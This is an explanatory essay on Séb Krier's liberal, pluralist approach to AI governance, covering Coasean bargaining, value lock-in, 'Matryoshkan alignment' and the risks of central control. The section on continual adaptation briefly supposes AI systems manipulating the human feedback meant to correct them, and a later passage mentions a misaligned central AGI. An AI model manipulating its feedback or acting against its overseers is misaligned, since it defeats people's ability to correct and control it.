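# Séb Krier's political philosophy: liberalism, pluralism and avoiding value lock-in

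## Who is Séb Krier, and which liberal ideas does he draw on?

Séb (Sébastien) Krier is a lawyer by training who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind. He also writes about AI and politics in a personal capacity, mostly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people do. He wants many institutions, markets and communities to govern AGI within a common legal framework, and he opposes plans that would build it around one authority or one set of values. For this position he draws on the economists Friedrich Hayek and Ronald Coase, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, and the philosopher John Stuart Mill.

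### Career and writings

Krier practised law at international firms before joining the British government's Office for Artificial Intelligence in 2018. He started there as a policy adviser, according to the Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust's *Sebastien Krier*, and later became head of regulation. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Séb Krier*, he led a review of AI across the public sector and designed policy on the oversight of automated decisions. After a period at Stanford's Cyber Policy Centre, he moved to DeepMind. He is Frontier Policy Development Lead there ("frontier" here means the most capable AI systems), according to the Foresight Institute's *Séb Krier*.

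Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), a long guest essay for the Cosmos Institute, is the fullest statement of his politics. The institute runs fellowships for technologists interested in philosophy. He wrote the essay alone, with a note that he was writing in a personal capacity. He also writes his posts alone, including one that the economics blog Marginal Revolution reproduced as *Seb Krier* (2026). The most revealing interview is Benzell and Fradkin's *Seb Krier on AGI, the Coasean Singularity, and EDM*, which the two economists conducted for their podcast. He speaks for himself there too, not for DeepMind.

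Two joint papers from 2025 need more care as evidence of Krier's own views. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) examines how AGI could push a free society towards an overbearing state or a helpless one. Krier is the last of its three authors and the only one listed without an affiliation. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing ... quilt* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) argues against aligning AI to a single ethics. Alignment means making an AI system act on intended goals or values, and whose values those should be is disputed. Krier is the fourth of six authors, and a disclaimer states that the opinions are the authors' own and do not represent Google DeepMind as a whole. The paper's central framework comes from a 2024 paper by Leibo and thirteen co-authors, who did not include Krier.

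Krier's name on a joint paper shows that he was willing to stand behind it, but not much about which sentences he wrote or would defend hardest. In his solo essay, he quotes the quilt image with approval and tells readers who want a central guarantee of good AI behaviour that they will have to muddle through. He also rejects both an all-controlling state and no state at all, which is the basic argument of his paper with Bullock and Hammond. So it is fair to attribute the practical conclusions of both papers to him. It is less safe to attribute the quilt paper's more radical philosophy to him, such as Leibo and colleagues' claim that even what people ordinarily call facts depend on culturally contingent norms of evidence. Krier's political case does not need that claim, and he does not make it in his solo essay.

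### Hayek, Coase and Ostrom

The solo essay opens with a problem for anyone who favours liberty: one person's free choice often imposes costs or benefits on people who did not agree to it. Economists call these effects externalities. Krier, an admirer of markets, makes a large concession by accepting Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz's 1986 finding that externalities are the norm, because information is imperfect and many markets are missing. He adds that market failure on this scale gave modern regulation its intellectual basis. If externalities are everywhere, there seems to be a case everywhere for a public authority to correct them.

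Krier's reason for doubting that the authority could do the job well comes from Hayek. The knowledge it would need is scattered among individuals, and much of it is tacit, meaning that people act on it without writing it down. When a family chooses a flat, for example, a city planner can look up rents and commuting times, but does not know that a grandmother two streets away collects the children from school, or that the father works nights and needs a bedroom at the back. The rent the family is willing to pay conveys some of that knowledge to landlords and builders, who never learn the reasons. Krier makes much the same point through the urban planner Alain Bertaud, who argued that planners cannot know why households choose the locations they do.

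Krier also applies the argument to AI itself. He told Benzell and Fradkin that he does not expect one giant model to guess everything correctly, because so much local knowledge remains uncodified. He expects a layer of software closer to users to adapt AI to their circumstances.

Hayek's argument doesn't account for externalities. The rent on the flat may reflect the grandmother, but not the smoke that the family's stove sends into the flat above. Coase addressed this problem by arguing that if bargaining were cheap and easy, the person who causes a nuisance and the person who suffers it could settle the matter by private agreement and payment, without a regulator.

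Krier's own example of late-night noise shows how this works. Suppose, with figures chosen only for illustration, that continuing a party past eleven is worth £100 to the host and a quiet night is worth £60 to the only neighbour who can hear it. If the neighbour has a right to quiet, the host can offer him £80, and both do better than they would under a strict curfew. If the host has a right to make noise, the neighbour would have to pay at least £100 to stop the party. That is more than quiet is worth to him, so he pays nothing and the party goes on. The party happens in both cases, as long as the sums are too small to affect what either can afford, but the initial right determines who ends up richer.

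The first deal produces a gain of £40, the difference between the two valuations. If finding the affected neighbour, agreeing a price and enforcing the agreement cost more than £40, there will be no deal. These transaction costs rise quickly when forty households can hear the music, so a council takes the cheaper option and sets a curfew for everyone. Krier sees much of modern government as a second-best solution of this kind, which societies adopted because bargaining cost too much. He adds, correctly, that Coase treated a world without transaction costs as a theoretical benchmark, not a description of the real world.

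Ostrom studied communities that make their own rules for governing shared resources, such as fisheries and forests. In a fishing village with a handful of good spots, for example, the boats might take turns, and a skipper who jumped the queue would have to face the skipper whose turn it was. The villagers would run this themselves, without a ministry drawing up the rota or anyone selling the spots. Ostrom is also associated with polycentric governance, in which several overlapping centres of authority share rule-making. Leibo and colleagues apply this idea to AI, and would give users, app developers, platforms and regulators each a share of the decisions about how a system should behave.

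Krier says Coase and Ostrom both show that order from below can work better than rules from above, and that both point to transaction costs as the obstacle. He thinks AI agents (systems that act and negotiate on a person's behalf) could largely remove those costs. This argument fits Coase closely but Ostrom less well. The fishers in the example manage without prices, relying on long acquaintance and on being able to see one another's boats, so it is not obvious that they need the price system Krier proposes to give the "bargainers of Coase and Ostrom". He does see a risk here, and told Benzell and Fradkin that reciprocity and good neighbourliness are norms worth keeping outside the market.

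### Is he a classical liberal?

Classical liberalism is the tradition that favours individual liberty, limited government, the rule of law and markets. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Before Leviathan Wakes* (2026), people in American policy circles also use the term to signal that they have libertarian impulses and have given some thought to what the state is for.

Krier has called himself a classical liberal, though only in passing. Benzell and Fradkin had asked him who holds the relevant right when a colleague in the next office does not wash. He answered that his bias was "freedom maximizing a classical liberal or something" and sided with the unwashed colleague, citing Mill's harm principle, which holds that society may restrain a person only to prevent harm to others. Fradkin replied that the smell did harm him. The exchange was mostly a joke, but his reply raises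 a standard difficulty for Mill, whose principle cannot be applied until somebody has decided what counts as harm. Krier thinks such questions are political, and that existing law and democratic procedure have to settle them.

The other reading he describes fits the label. Ten years ago, he told them, he would have named Mill's *On Liberty* as the book that had influenced him most. He has read *Marginal Revolution* for about fifteen years, and he counts the economics bloggers around George Mason University and the Adam Smith Institute in London among his influences. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of very capable AI, was part of the reason he left legal practice. The solo essay never uses the phrase "classical liberal", so the term is best taken as a fair description of his arguments that he has loosely accepted once.

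Krier is less confident about liberalism's prospects than some of its defenders. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) defends the standard arguments that markets aggregate information and that democracies can correct errors and accommodate reasonable pluralism, and concludes that these arguments largely survive transformative AI and even space colonisation. Bullock and colleagues treat liberal institutions as a balance that depends on history and technology and is not guaranteed to last. Krier expresses the same worry in his post on Marginal Revolution. He wants people to use AI to reform liberal democracy, the separation of powers and free speech protections, and he wants technologists to work with constitutional scholars and game theorists instead of reinventing politics from first principles.

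### Value pluralism and value lock-in

Among philosophers, value pluralism usually means that there are many genuine goods, which can conflict and cannot be ranked on a single scale. Lehrer (2025), in *AI Safety Requires Pluralism, Not a Single Moral Operating System*, has something like this in mind when he asks for competing virtues to coexist. The sense that matters for Krier is more political. It holds that disagreement about values is lasting and that institutions should be designed for it. For example, two sisters may disagree for life over whether the one who nursed their mother should inherit more. The family needs a law of wills that both sisters can live under, and a pluralist in this sense does not need to know which sister, if either, is right.

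Value lock-in occurs when one set of values becomes so entrenched that later generations cannot revise it. *Questions about Value Lock-in, Paternalism, and Empowerment* links it to paternalism because whoever shapes AI now may be limiting the freedom of people who come later. Churches and empires have also tried to make their values permanent, but they had to rely on many people who disagreed, disobeyed and eventually died.

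AI could change that. A bank with a thousand loan officers has, in effect, a thousand slightly different views of who deserves credit. If it replaces them with one model, it applies a single view to every case, and the officers who might have argued for a different policy are gone. If its competitors buy the same model, an applicant refused by one bank will probably be refused by the next. If the same happens in hiring, teaching, medical advice and the moderation of public debate, a few systems could apply the same values to an enormous number of decisions.

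This kind of uniformity becomes lock-in only if something else makes the values hard to change, such as an owner nobody can remove or a public that forms its opinions through the system it would need to question. Otherwise, AI might even make values easier to revise, because a company can retrain a model faster than the members of a profession change their minds.

Krier has views that bear on both conditions, though neither the solo essay nor the quilt paper uses the phrase "value lock-in". On Marginal Revolution he observes that slow and wasteful organisations have served as an indirect hedge, because an order loses force as it passes through officials with their own aims. Once AI agents carry out orders faithfully, that protection disappears, so the "rules of the game" matter more than ever. In the solo essay, he also wants a personal agent's values to change as its user's do.

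Krier also expects a great variety of specialised agents rather than one dominant system, though he allows that many of them may descend from a few common models. That variety is a real protection only if customisation extends to the agents' values. If it changes only their tone and tasks, the thousand loan officers will still decide according to the same values.

### Between two camps

Krier disagrees with two groups. The first likens AGI to a weapon of mass destruction and concludes that a central authority must control it, perhaps by merging the laboratories into a government monopoly. He calls this view myopic because it focuses on what AGI could destroy and overlooks how it could help with coordination and government. He associates the second group with "e/acc" (effective accelerationism), a movement for developing AI as fast as possible with little or no regulation. He thinks this group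 wrongly assumes that a society can do without the state. Krier wants the state to be a "framework guarantor" that enforces basic rights, contracts and safety limits and leaves most other coordination to bargaining.

Krier names nobody in either camp, which makes his middle position look rarer than it is. Most AI policy consists of measures such as audits, liability rules and reporting duties, and the people who write it, as Krier did at the Office for AI, want neither a monopoly nor a free-for-all. His distinctive claim is therefore the narrower one that AI itself could move many decisions from regulators to private or local agreement.

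His rejection of the centralisers also depends on a forecast about how quickly AI will change society. If AI systems that help to build their successors became overwhelmingly powerful within days, courts and markets would have no time to respond, and the case for a single authority would be much stronger. In *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in his newsletter Technologik, Krier separates the improvement of models from its effects on society, and suspects that better AI will have more trouble removing the barriers to those effects than people assume. He also told Benzell and Fradkin that alignment has gone better than he would have guessed a decade ago, and that the harder part may be deciding whose values an AI system should follow. A reader who expects a much faster transition, or who thinks the technical problem is far from solved, can accept everything in Hayek, Coase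 and Ostrom and still want more central control than Krier does.

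## Why does he oppose aligning AI to a single set of values?

Krier thinks nobody should build AI on the hope that people with enough time and information would all come to want the same things. If they did, there would be no need to decide whose values an AI system should follow, because it could serve the ones they shared. The quilt paper, which he wrote with five colleagues, argues against this hope at length. His solo essay adds an alternative, in which an AI agent obeys the law first, then the terms of the company that provides it, and within those limits its user.

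### The Axiom of Rational Convergence

Leibo and colleagues call this hope the Axiom of Rational Convergence. It is the assumption that rational people would agree on one ethics under ideal conditions, with plenty of time, information and reasoning ability, and no bias or coercion. They think much alignment work relies on this assumption, often implicitly, especially in the tradition around LessWrong, an online forum devoted to rationality and AI risk.

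Leibo and colleagues call convergence an "axiom" to suggest that the assumption is optional. Euclid's geometry rests on an assumption about parallel lines, and replacing it gives the geometries of curved surfaces, which are just as consistent. Leibo and colleagues suspect that a theory of safe AI can likewise do without convergence, but they do not prove it. Even if they are right, such a theory could be consistent and still wrong about the world, just as the geometry of a curved surface is wrong for a flat floor.

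They offer persistent disagreement as evidence that the axiom is doubtful as well as optional. Christians hold that each person has a single, indivisible soul, while Buddhists deny that such a soul exists. Some people think fair shares are equal, while others think they should depend on need, effort or rank, and these views lead to quite different wages and schools. They cite work in moral and political psychology to argue that such disputes persist even when people have education, information and time to think.

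The evidence of disagreement can't refute the axiom, because the axiom is about ideal conditions, and no one has ever lived in them. One of the works Leibo and colleagues cite, by the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, is about motivated reasoning, a bias that ideal conditions would remove. But the evidence does support the more modest claim that AI systems will operate among people as they are, and that those people will go on disagreeing for as long as anyone can sensibly plan. Krier's politics depends only on this claim. Leibo and colleagues come close to it when they propose to study whether humanity is moving toward agreement, instead of assuming that it is.

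They also explain how a designer could impose values on others by accident. Children learn all of their culture's rules together, and adults often punish them the same way for breaking a pointless rule as for breaking a vital one. A girl who gets the same scolding for putting her elbows on the table as for hitting her brother has no easy way to tell, later on, which rule the rest of the world shares. If she later writes a "universal" minimum of ethics for an AI system, she will probably include some of her own culture's customs.

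Leibo and colleagues think the axiom reflects an attitude that the blogger Scott Alexander called mistake theory, which treats disagreement as a sign that somebody is wrong. They prefer a version of what he called conflict theory, in which people may disagree because their interests and ways of life differ. Legislators can pass laws without ever agreeing about what is good, because they follow the legislature's procedures. A litigant who loses may accept the ruling because she thinks the court was fair, or only because bailiffs will enforce it. On this view, courts, legislatures and habits of compromise do much more than shared values to hold a society together. So instead of asking how to align AI with human values, Leibo and colleagues ask "How can we live together?"

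They think the change of question matters even to a reader who cares only about preventing catastrophe. An actual plan to prevent human extinction has to settle what people should give up now and who should bear the burden. Some cultures also rank sacred values above survival, so the goal is less widely shared than it sounds. Governments that reject the terms may never join, and those that do join will be tempted to leave the sacrifices to others. A safety plan that ignores these disagreements could fail for lack of cooperation, even if its engineering is good.

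### Four principles and two assistants

The authors compare two assistants that could run on the same model, one that helps employees with broken laptops and one that helps a comedian write. A mildly offensive joke may be what the comedian wants, but it would be inappropriate in the support chat. A model that receives only the words of a request has no information about the setting, which in their analogy could be a quiet library or a noisy casino, so its designers make it behave as if it were always in the library. They think this is why general-purpose chatbots are bland, and they don't expect greater intelligence to fix it.

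Leibo and colleagues propose four principles. One is contextual grounding, which means giving the system information about its setting. The support assistant might know that the user joined the company on Monday, and the comedy assistant that the set is for a late-night club rather than a school. Much of this information is personal, and they accept that collecting it will be controversial. They suggest safeguards such as processing data on the user's own device.

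Community customisation lets the people who use a system shape its norms, within limits that wider society sets. A comedy club could allow jokes about its regulars that an outsider would find cruel. With continual adaptation, the system keeps learning from approval and disapproval after its release, so it drops a joke about a politician in the week of his funeral. Under polycentric governance, the regulator might forbid incitement, the platform might forbid harassment, and the app's developer might forbid swearing, while the comedian chooses whom to joke about.

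The example of the two assistants supports the first principle well but pluralism only weakly. Two people with identical values would agree that the joke belongs in the club and not in the support chat. So would somebody who believed in a single universal ethics, since one rule can require different behaviour in different places. The paper has a harder example elsewhere, a religious baker who refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding. An AI system taking the bakery's orders would have to follow either the baker's norms or the couple's, and no amount of information about the setting could determine which. Somebody with authority would have to decide, so the paper's approach relies mostly on polycentric governance when values clash. The paper calls for each centre of authority to have defined responsibilities but doesn't explain who defines them.

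Continual adaptation has a different weakness, because it assumes that the system will respond to disapproval. When Leibo and colleagues posted the paper on LessWrong, a commenter who expected fully autonomous, superhuman AI before 2028 complained that a discussion of polite chatbots missed the point. A co-author replied that awkward chatbots are only the most common case today, and that the lessons will carry over as people give AI more authority. In the paper, Leibo and colleagues call for decentralised feedback that grows stronger when an AI system tries to manipulate it. That would address the worry if anyone knew how to build it, but the paper doesn't explain how.

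### Matryoshkan alignment

Krier proposes a simpler scheme, which he calls "Matryoshkan alignment" after the Russian nesting dolls. It assumes that an agent has no single master. He describes three layers, though he allows that there could be more. The outermost layer is the law, so no agent may help with fraud or an attack on a hospital's computers, however its owner has set it up. The company that provides the agent sets the second layer through its terms, and it may refuse lawful requests that it considers harmful to its brand or community. The innermost layer is the user, whose values the agent should serve as fully as the outer layers allow.

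Suppose a tenant tells her AI agent to get her deposit back from her old landlord by any means. She has lost the cleaning receipt. A convincing fake might settle the matter, but the agent won't make one because that would be fraud. It could lawfully post her true account of the landlord's behaviour on every local forum, but her provider doesn't let its agents publish complaints about named private individuals, though a rival provider's agent might post it.

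The agent still has to write the letter, and what it writes depends on the tenant's own values. She needs a reference from the landlord and hates quarrels, so the agent writes politely, encloses photographs of the clean kitchen and suggests a date for payment. The same model could write a much ruder letter for a tenant who was leaving the country and enjoyed a fight.

The outer layers only forbid things, so nobody has to agree on what a good letter is. This is how the scheme avoids a single set of values. It does require an agent that can identify its user's values and act on them, and Krier admits that designing such an agent and showing that it is faithful is the hardest part. He doesn't expect anyone to "solve" this problem. He argues that the invention of writing didn't guarantee that what people wrote would be true, and that how much truth a society has depends on its institutions. He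 told Benzell and Fradkin that he prefers "intent following" to "alignment", which people use for too many things. He also told them he wouldn't stake everything on a "pure-hearted" model when laws, norms and protocols outside it can discourage or punish bad behaviour.

The quilt paper would give communities a say over how AI behaves, while Krier's three layers go straight from the company to the individual. His scheme therefore protects dissenters more and communities less. For example, a religious school might want its homework assistant to teach the school's view of marriage. Under the quilt paper's principles, the school has a claim of its own as a community. In Krier's scheme, it would have to act as a provider whose terms the families accept, and a family that objected could switch to another provider.

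### Lock-in, in his own words

Krier's concern about value lock-in is partly an inference from these arguments. He comes closest to stating it in *Controlling Tools or Aligning Creatures?* (The Cognitive Revolution, 2025), a conversation with Emmett Shear, the founder of the AI alignment company Softmax. Krier says he dislikes the idea of finding a few values and deciding to "cement them in time forever". He would rather have a process like liberal democracy, in which people with different ideas can clash and still coexist, and values emerge over time. He also applies this to himself, saying that he doesn't know all his own goals and thinks most people discover theirs as they go along.

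Shear agreed with Krier about the process, but for different philosophical reasons. Shear is a moral realist, which means he thinks people can discover moral truths, as they did when they realised that slavery was wrong. He therefore thinks we should never treat morality as finished. Krier said his own intuitions came more from political science than from realism.

Two people can reach the same conclusion from such different starting points, which suggests that a person can oppose lock-in without rejecting the Axiom of Rational Convergence. Someone who expects humanity to agree eventually still has good reason to keep values open to revision if she thinks that agreement is a long way off.

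### Would coherent extrapolated volition lock anything in?

This is a problem for the quilt paper, given the view it chose to argue against. The paper's main example of mistake theory is coherent extrapolated volition, an idea from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He proposed in 2004 that a powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and "had grown up farther together", a phrase Leibo and colleagues quote.

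On that definition, the proposal leaves room for moral growth and doesn't freeze the values of 2004. A defender could say that in a slave-owning society, the procedure would have been based on what the owners would have wanted after learning better, rather than what they wanted at the time. It might even seem a better guard against lock-in than a constitution, which can't improve until people learn.

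Leibo and colleagues object that the procedure puts an imagined will above the preferences people actually express. In the slavery example, abolitionists had to persuade people, and their opponents could answer back at every step. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI predicts where the argument would end and acts on that prediction. If it is wrong about some people, they have no obvious way to show it, because their protests count only as what they think before they have grown up. The proposal avoids freezing today's values, but it could still deny people control over how their values are revised, so Krier's preference for a political process is a reasonable response.

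On LessWrong, a commenter objected that Yudkowsky's AI would act only where human values are coherent, and would not invent agreement where none exists. A co-author replied for Leibo and colleagues that somebody still has to judge where values cohere, and will do so from inside a particular culture. The result could look exactly like invented agreement to people in another culture. This is a fair criticism of any version that somebody might actually build, but it applies equally to anyone who says that a norm is widely shared, as the quilt paper does.

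Another commenter thought the paper had misunderstood its opponents. Most people who fear that AI will kill everyone, the commenter wrote, are trying to make it follow human goals, not looking for an objective morality. The commenter quoted Yudkowsky's later *List of Lethalities*, in which he would count alignment as solved if anyone survived at all. The author replied that people in the field may confuse the two aims without noticing. Some of them may, but someone who only wants AI not to kill everyone doesn't need a theory of convergence, and the quilt paper contains little argument against that position.

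### Does a liberal framework lock in liberalism?

Krier's alternative entrenches some values too. No Set Gauge's *The Technology of Liberalism*, which otherwise supports liberal ideas, notes, "Locking in inviolable rights is a type of lock-in too." It gives the example of an absolute right to own unlimited computing power and use it however one likes. Such a right may be harmless today, but it would protect torturers if people could one day simulate minds that suffer.

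Leibo and colleagues answer that the norms which make coexistence possible, including the condemnation of extreme acts such as war crimes, are products of history rather than timeless truths. Within systems such as liberal democracy, people defend these norms for the practical reason that they protect pluralism. Leibo and colleagues deny that this is relativism. A quilt can have any pattern but falls apart if the stitching is bad, and people can study which ways of handling conflict work.

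This answers a philosopher who asks whether liberal norms are eternal, but it doesn't help much with lock-in, because a norm can be an accident of history and still be impossible to change. Krier's better reply to lock-in is to start from the rights that centuries of court decisions have produced and let democratic politics change them, though he admits that democratic politics has become slow and dysfunctional. *Liberalism Forever* gives him some support by arguing that people who fear lock-in underestimate how often liberal institutions have avoided predicted disasters. The framework still isn't neutral, because someone who believes that one faith should govern everybody won't get that from Krier, whatever the procedure.

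The appeal to practical reasons also has trouble with cruelty that doesn't affect anyone outside the community that practises it. A fourth LessWrong commenter liked the quilt but thought that some practices are atrocities, and that one should oppose the communities that cherish them instead of compromising. Practical reasons easily justify opposing war crimes, since these threaten everyone's peace. But a remote sect that beats its daughters doesn't threaten anyone else's peace, and if the aim is only to prevent destabilising conflict, the easiest policy may be to leave the sect alone.

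Krier can condemn the sect more easily because his scheme starts from the individual, so the daughters have rights directly under the law rather than through a community. But he can do so only because he doesn't let the sect's bargaining or customs override those rights. Protecting them is a value he is willing to entrench, at least until a legislature changes it.

### One base model under many communities

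The quilt paper allows one general-purpose model to serve as the template for many specialised ones. Its maker would keep control of the basic safety guardrails, and downstream developers would adapt the rest. This is efficient, but it is hard to reconcile with Leibo and colleagues' view that even a minimal set of ethical constraints reflects the culture of its designers. If they are right, the guardrails of a shared model carry the assumptions of a few companies into every community that builds on it, and those communities can't change them.

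Values also enter a model through its training, not only through its guardrails. Zuckerman (2025), in *Gramsci’s Nightmare*, points out that the text language models learn from comes disproportionately from Wikipedia editors, bloggers and other people who wrote online early this century, and that the models absorb their outlook. The company then trains the model to give some answers and refuse others. Tech Policy Press’ *How LLM Alignment Can Help Counteract Big Tech’s Centralization of Power* describes this step as how companies keep control of their models’ output. A village school and a trade union could each adapt such a model carefully and still share premises that neither chose.

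Krier's answer is competition. He argues that more companies are building general models, that costs are falling, and that many others can now modify a model for their own purposes. He thinks users are less tied to an AI provider than to a social network, where they stay because their friends are there. He expects people to quickly abandon an agent that doesn't serve them as switching becomes almost effortless. His employer is one of the companies whose power this argument makes look tolerable. The argument may still be right, but his confidence doesn't replace evidence about how often people switch and what they find when they do.

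Competition should work well against faults that users notice and that some rival lacks. If one company's agent lectures people about their diet, another company can sell one that doesn't. Competition works much less well against a bias that all the companies' agents have learned from the same writing, because users have no better product to switch to and may never notice it.

Krier's own plans could also make switching harder. He wants each agent to build a detailed model of its user's preferences and circumstances over many conversations, and he says the user should have complete control of that profile. His argument still holds if that control includes the right to transfer the profile to a competitor in a form its agent can use. Otherwise, a user who dislikes her provider's values will have to start again with an agent that knows nothing about her, and most people would tolerate a lot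 before doing that.

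## Why does he distrust central control of AI, and what does he leave to the state?

A public authority might correct a bias that all AI models share if competition doesn't. Krier distrusts that solution because he thinks a central authority would know too little to decide well, and that citizens would struggle to stop it from abusing its power. AI makes it hard to hold both objections at once, because if it gave officials all the information they needed, the first objection would no longer apply and the second would become more serious.

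### Could AI give planners the knowledge they lack?

The argument about knowledge comes from Hayek, who held that much of what a planner needs to know is local or tacit, and that people reveal it only through their choices. The Soviet Union is the standard example. According to the IMF (2025), Soviet planners could manage standardised operations but struggled when technology was uncertain, because they had no benchmarks for telling which factories were performing badly.

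*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025), a chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research volume, argues that AI could make central control more efficient than Hayek thought possible. It models a headquarters and two local managers, who might run cafés in the same chain. Each manager decides how hard to work at learning her neighbourhood's tastes, and no contract can specify that effort. If she owns her café, she works harder because she keeps some of the benefit even if she falls out with headquarters. If headquarters owns both cafés, it can coordinate them, which makes everyone's effort more valuable.

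The result depends on α, the share of the value of a manager's extra effort that she could realise without headquarters, and λ, the factor by which joint direction multiplies that value. Central ownership produces more whenever λ > 1 + 3α. If a manager could realise a fifth of the value alone, for example, central ownership produces more when coordination raises the value of effort by more than 60 per cent. The 3 comes from the rule for dividing the proceeds, which gives what a manager could add alone three times the weight of what she could add with headquarters but without the other manager.

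In Hayek's case, the manager's knowledge can't leave her head, so her café is no use to headquarters without her, and the managers should own the cafés. AI changes this by turning what she knows into data that headquarters can own, and the formula applies again.

AI also increases how much headquarters can process. With N cafés, of which headquarters can handle only K, the condition becomes λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)). With ten cafés and α still at a fifth, coordination has to multiply the value of effort by about 2.5 if headquarters can handle five cafés, but only by about 1.24 if AI lets it handle all ten.

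The chapter's evidence comes from firms. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at its headquarters to direct when each shop mixed dough and handed out free samples. The market share of the four largest American retailers has risen from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent today. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig connect such trends to information technology in general, and accept that the trends may not predict the effects of more powerful AI. They expect some decisions to stay local, such as those that depend on rare cases with little data, but think these will make up a shrinking share of the economy.

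The chapter is better evidence that AI will produce larger firms than that it will make central planning work. In its model, the parties choose together who will own what. A real café chain buys flour at market prices and loses customers to its rivals if its software recommends the wrong biscuit, whereas a ministry that ran every café would have no rivals and would have to set the price of flour itself. Larger firms are still a problem for Krier. As Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out, they can lobby harder, and those that run AI systems can also influence what the public reads.

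*Liberalism Forever* accepts that AI may aggregate information without markets, but doubts that it can elicit that information without them. A shopper may not know what he would pay for peppermint ice cream until he sees it priced next to the vanilla. On a stronger view, which Hayek also held, his preference doesn't exist until he chooses. The Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning*, which responds to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, illustrates this with the Walkman. Sony's surveys found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. Its co-founder Akio Morita launched one anyway in 1979, and putting it on sale let people discover that they wanted it.

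The institute also published Krier's essay, so it is hardly neutral, but the example is a good one. It shows that somebody has to try things out at a price, but not that this has to be a private company. An AI planner could run thousands of trials, although no official would lose his own money when one failed.

A reader who commented on the institute's essay made what seems the better objection. Complete planning may be impossible, but states could still plan far more than they do now and do a lot of damage in the process. Most people who want central control of AI don't want to abolish prices. An inspector who has to decide whether a model can help someone make nerve gas needs technical expertise, not knowledge of consumers' tastes. Hayek's argument is strong against a state that uses AI to run the economy, but much weaker against one that controls a few AI laboratories.

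Krier's own plans further weaken Hayek's argument that officials lack the knowledge for central control. He wants personal agents to turn tacit wishes, such as how much quiet a newborn needs for a nap, into prices that machines can read. He also expects networks of agents to give governments detailed feedback on their policies as events unfold. Officials with access to those agents' records would have much of the knowledge they now lack. Krier wants encryption to keep the underlying data private, but that protection lasts only as long as the government respects it.

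### The narrow corridor

Bullock and colleagues base their argument about power on the "narrow corridor", Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's model, in which liberty survives only while the state and society balance each other. The corridor lies between the absent Leviathan, a state too weak to keep order or protect rights, and the despotic Leviathan, a state strong enough to suppress society. (Leviathan was the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's name for the sovereign state.) The corridor is narrow because officials and citizens both keep trying to gain power, and a new technology can suddenly give either an advantage.

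AGI could make the state too powerful or too weak. A state that adopts it early can monitor every street camera continuously, whereas officers used to check the footage only after someone reported a crime. If private groups adopt it faster than the state, they can create false identities and financial arrangements too complex for any tax office to follow, and the government may lose its ability to govern.

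Bullock and colleagues also warn of "perfect enforcement" of the law. Tesla's driving software had learned from human drivers to roll slowly through empty junctions where the law requires a full stop. Police usually overlook this when people do it. In 2022 the American road safety regulator used a recall to hold the software to the letter of the law, a standard that would seem draconian for human drivers. Many laws are tolerable only because nobody enforces them fully. The one benefit Bullock and colleagues see is that strict enforcement may embarrass legislators into repealing bad laws.

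They examine these pressures in agency decisions, the machinery of government and democratic input. Their example of an agency decision is the American tax authority's automated audits, which fall heavily on people who claim a tax credit for low earners, partly because their returns are simple enough for basic software to check. A more capable system could examine the complicated returns of the rich. But nobody can punish an AI official for getting a case wrong, and many agencies using the same model may all make the same mistake.

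A single AI system that copies itself as the work requires could replace a whole hierarchy of government officials. Bullock and colleagues expect that a very small number of people will then make the decisions unless the system's designers deliberately decentralise control. They consider such concentrated power incompatible with the institutions of a free society.

The third channel, democratic input, could change if citizens had "digital twins", AI models of each person that answer consultations or even vote for them. A citizen with an accurate twin would have a say in far more decisions than she has time to study. But she might stop taking part in politics herself, and anyone able to tamper with the twins could alter the results of consultations and votes.

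Bullock and colleagues propose safeguards that include privacy technology to offset surveillance, research into how AI systems reach their decisions, human oversight of automated agencies, and local trials of new institutions. They admire Community Notes on the social network X because anyone can inspect its published algorithm, which favours corrections that people from different political sides find useful. These measures are sensible for a government that wants to remain in the corridor, but Bullock and colleagues don't explain what would make a government that liked surveillance adopt them.

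### The framework guarantor

In his solo essay, Krier gives the state a narrower job that nobody else can do. As "framework guarantor", it defines and enforces property rights, contracts, criminal law and constitutional rights. If a haulage company's agent promises to pay residents for driving a diesel lorry down their street, and the company then refuses, a court has to make it pay. Krier rejects abolishing the state because private agreements are worth little without someone to enforce them and protect the parties from violence.

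Krier opposes a government monopoly on AI laboratories partly because a single authority that misaligned one central AGI would cause a catastrophe. If millions of people have their own agents instead, many agents will go wrong in small ways, and others can learn from those mistakes. That advantage shrinks if most of the agents are based on a few models.

*All Watched Over* (2026) gives a reason to expect this, arguing that AI systems are growing and moving into ever larger data centres, whereas computers have become smaller and more widely distributed since the 1970s. Krier accepts that training runs will keep growing, but replies that using the largest model for every task is too expensive, so companies will compress general models into cheaper ones for particular jobs. Both could be right if a few companies train the models and millions of people use them, but a government that wanted control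 would then have only a few data centres to seize.

The Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* concedes that checks on how people use AI can't undo this concentration among the laboratories, but argues that they still help because they make a laboratory answer to several authorities at once. For example, a medical licensing body can refuse to certify a clinic that relies on an unsafe model, and an insurer can charge the clinic more.

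Krier expects the state he envisions to be "a lot leaner" than today's. It might well write fewer rules about noise and parking. But it would need considerable technical capacity, because he also wants it to help poor people pay for AI agents, automate much of its own auditing and prevent catastrophes.

### Weapons that nobody can price

Krier agrees with critics who say that bargaining does nothing about biological or nuclear weapons. Bargaining can put a price on diesel fumes because a payment can leave both the driver and the residents better off. Someone who wants to release a pathogen isn't looking for such a deal. No payment could compensate the dead, and paying someone not to release a pathogen would encourage others to make the same threat.

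A "recipe for ruin" is a discovery, such as an easy way to build a nuclear weapon, that would let one person threaten civilisation. Krier calls this risk a form of "ultimate coercion" and sees preventing it as part of the state's basic duty to protect people from violence. He therefore thinks the state must forbid some actions outright, whatever the parties might agree.

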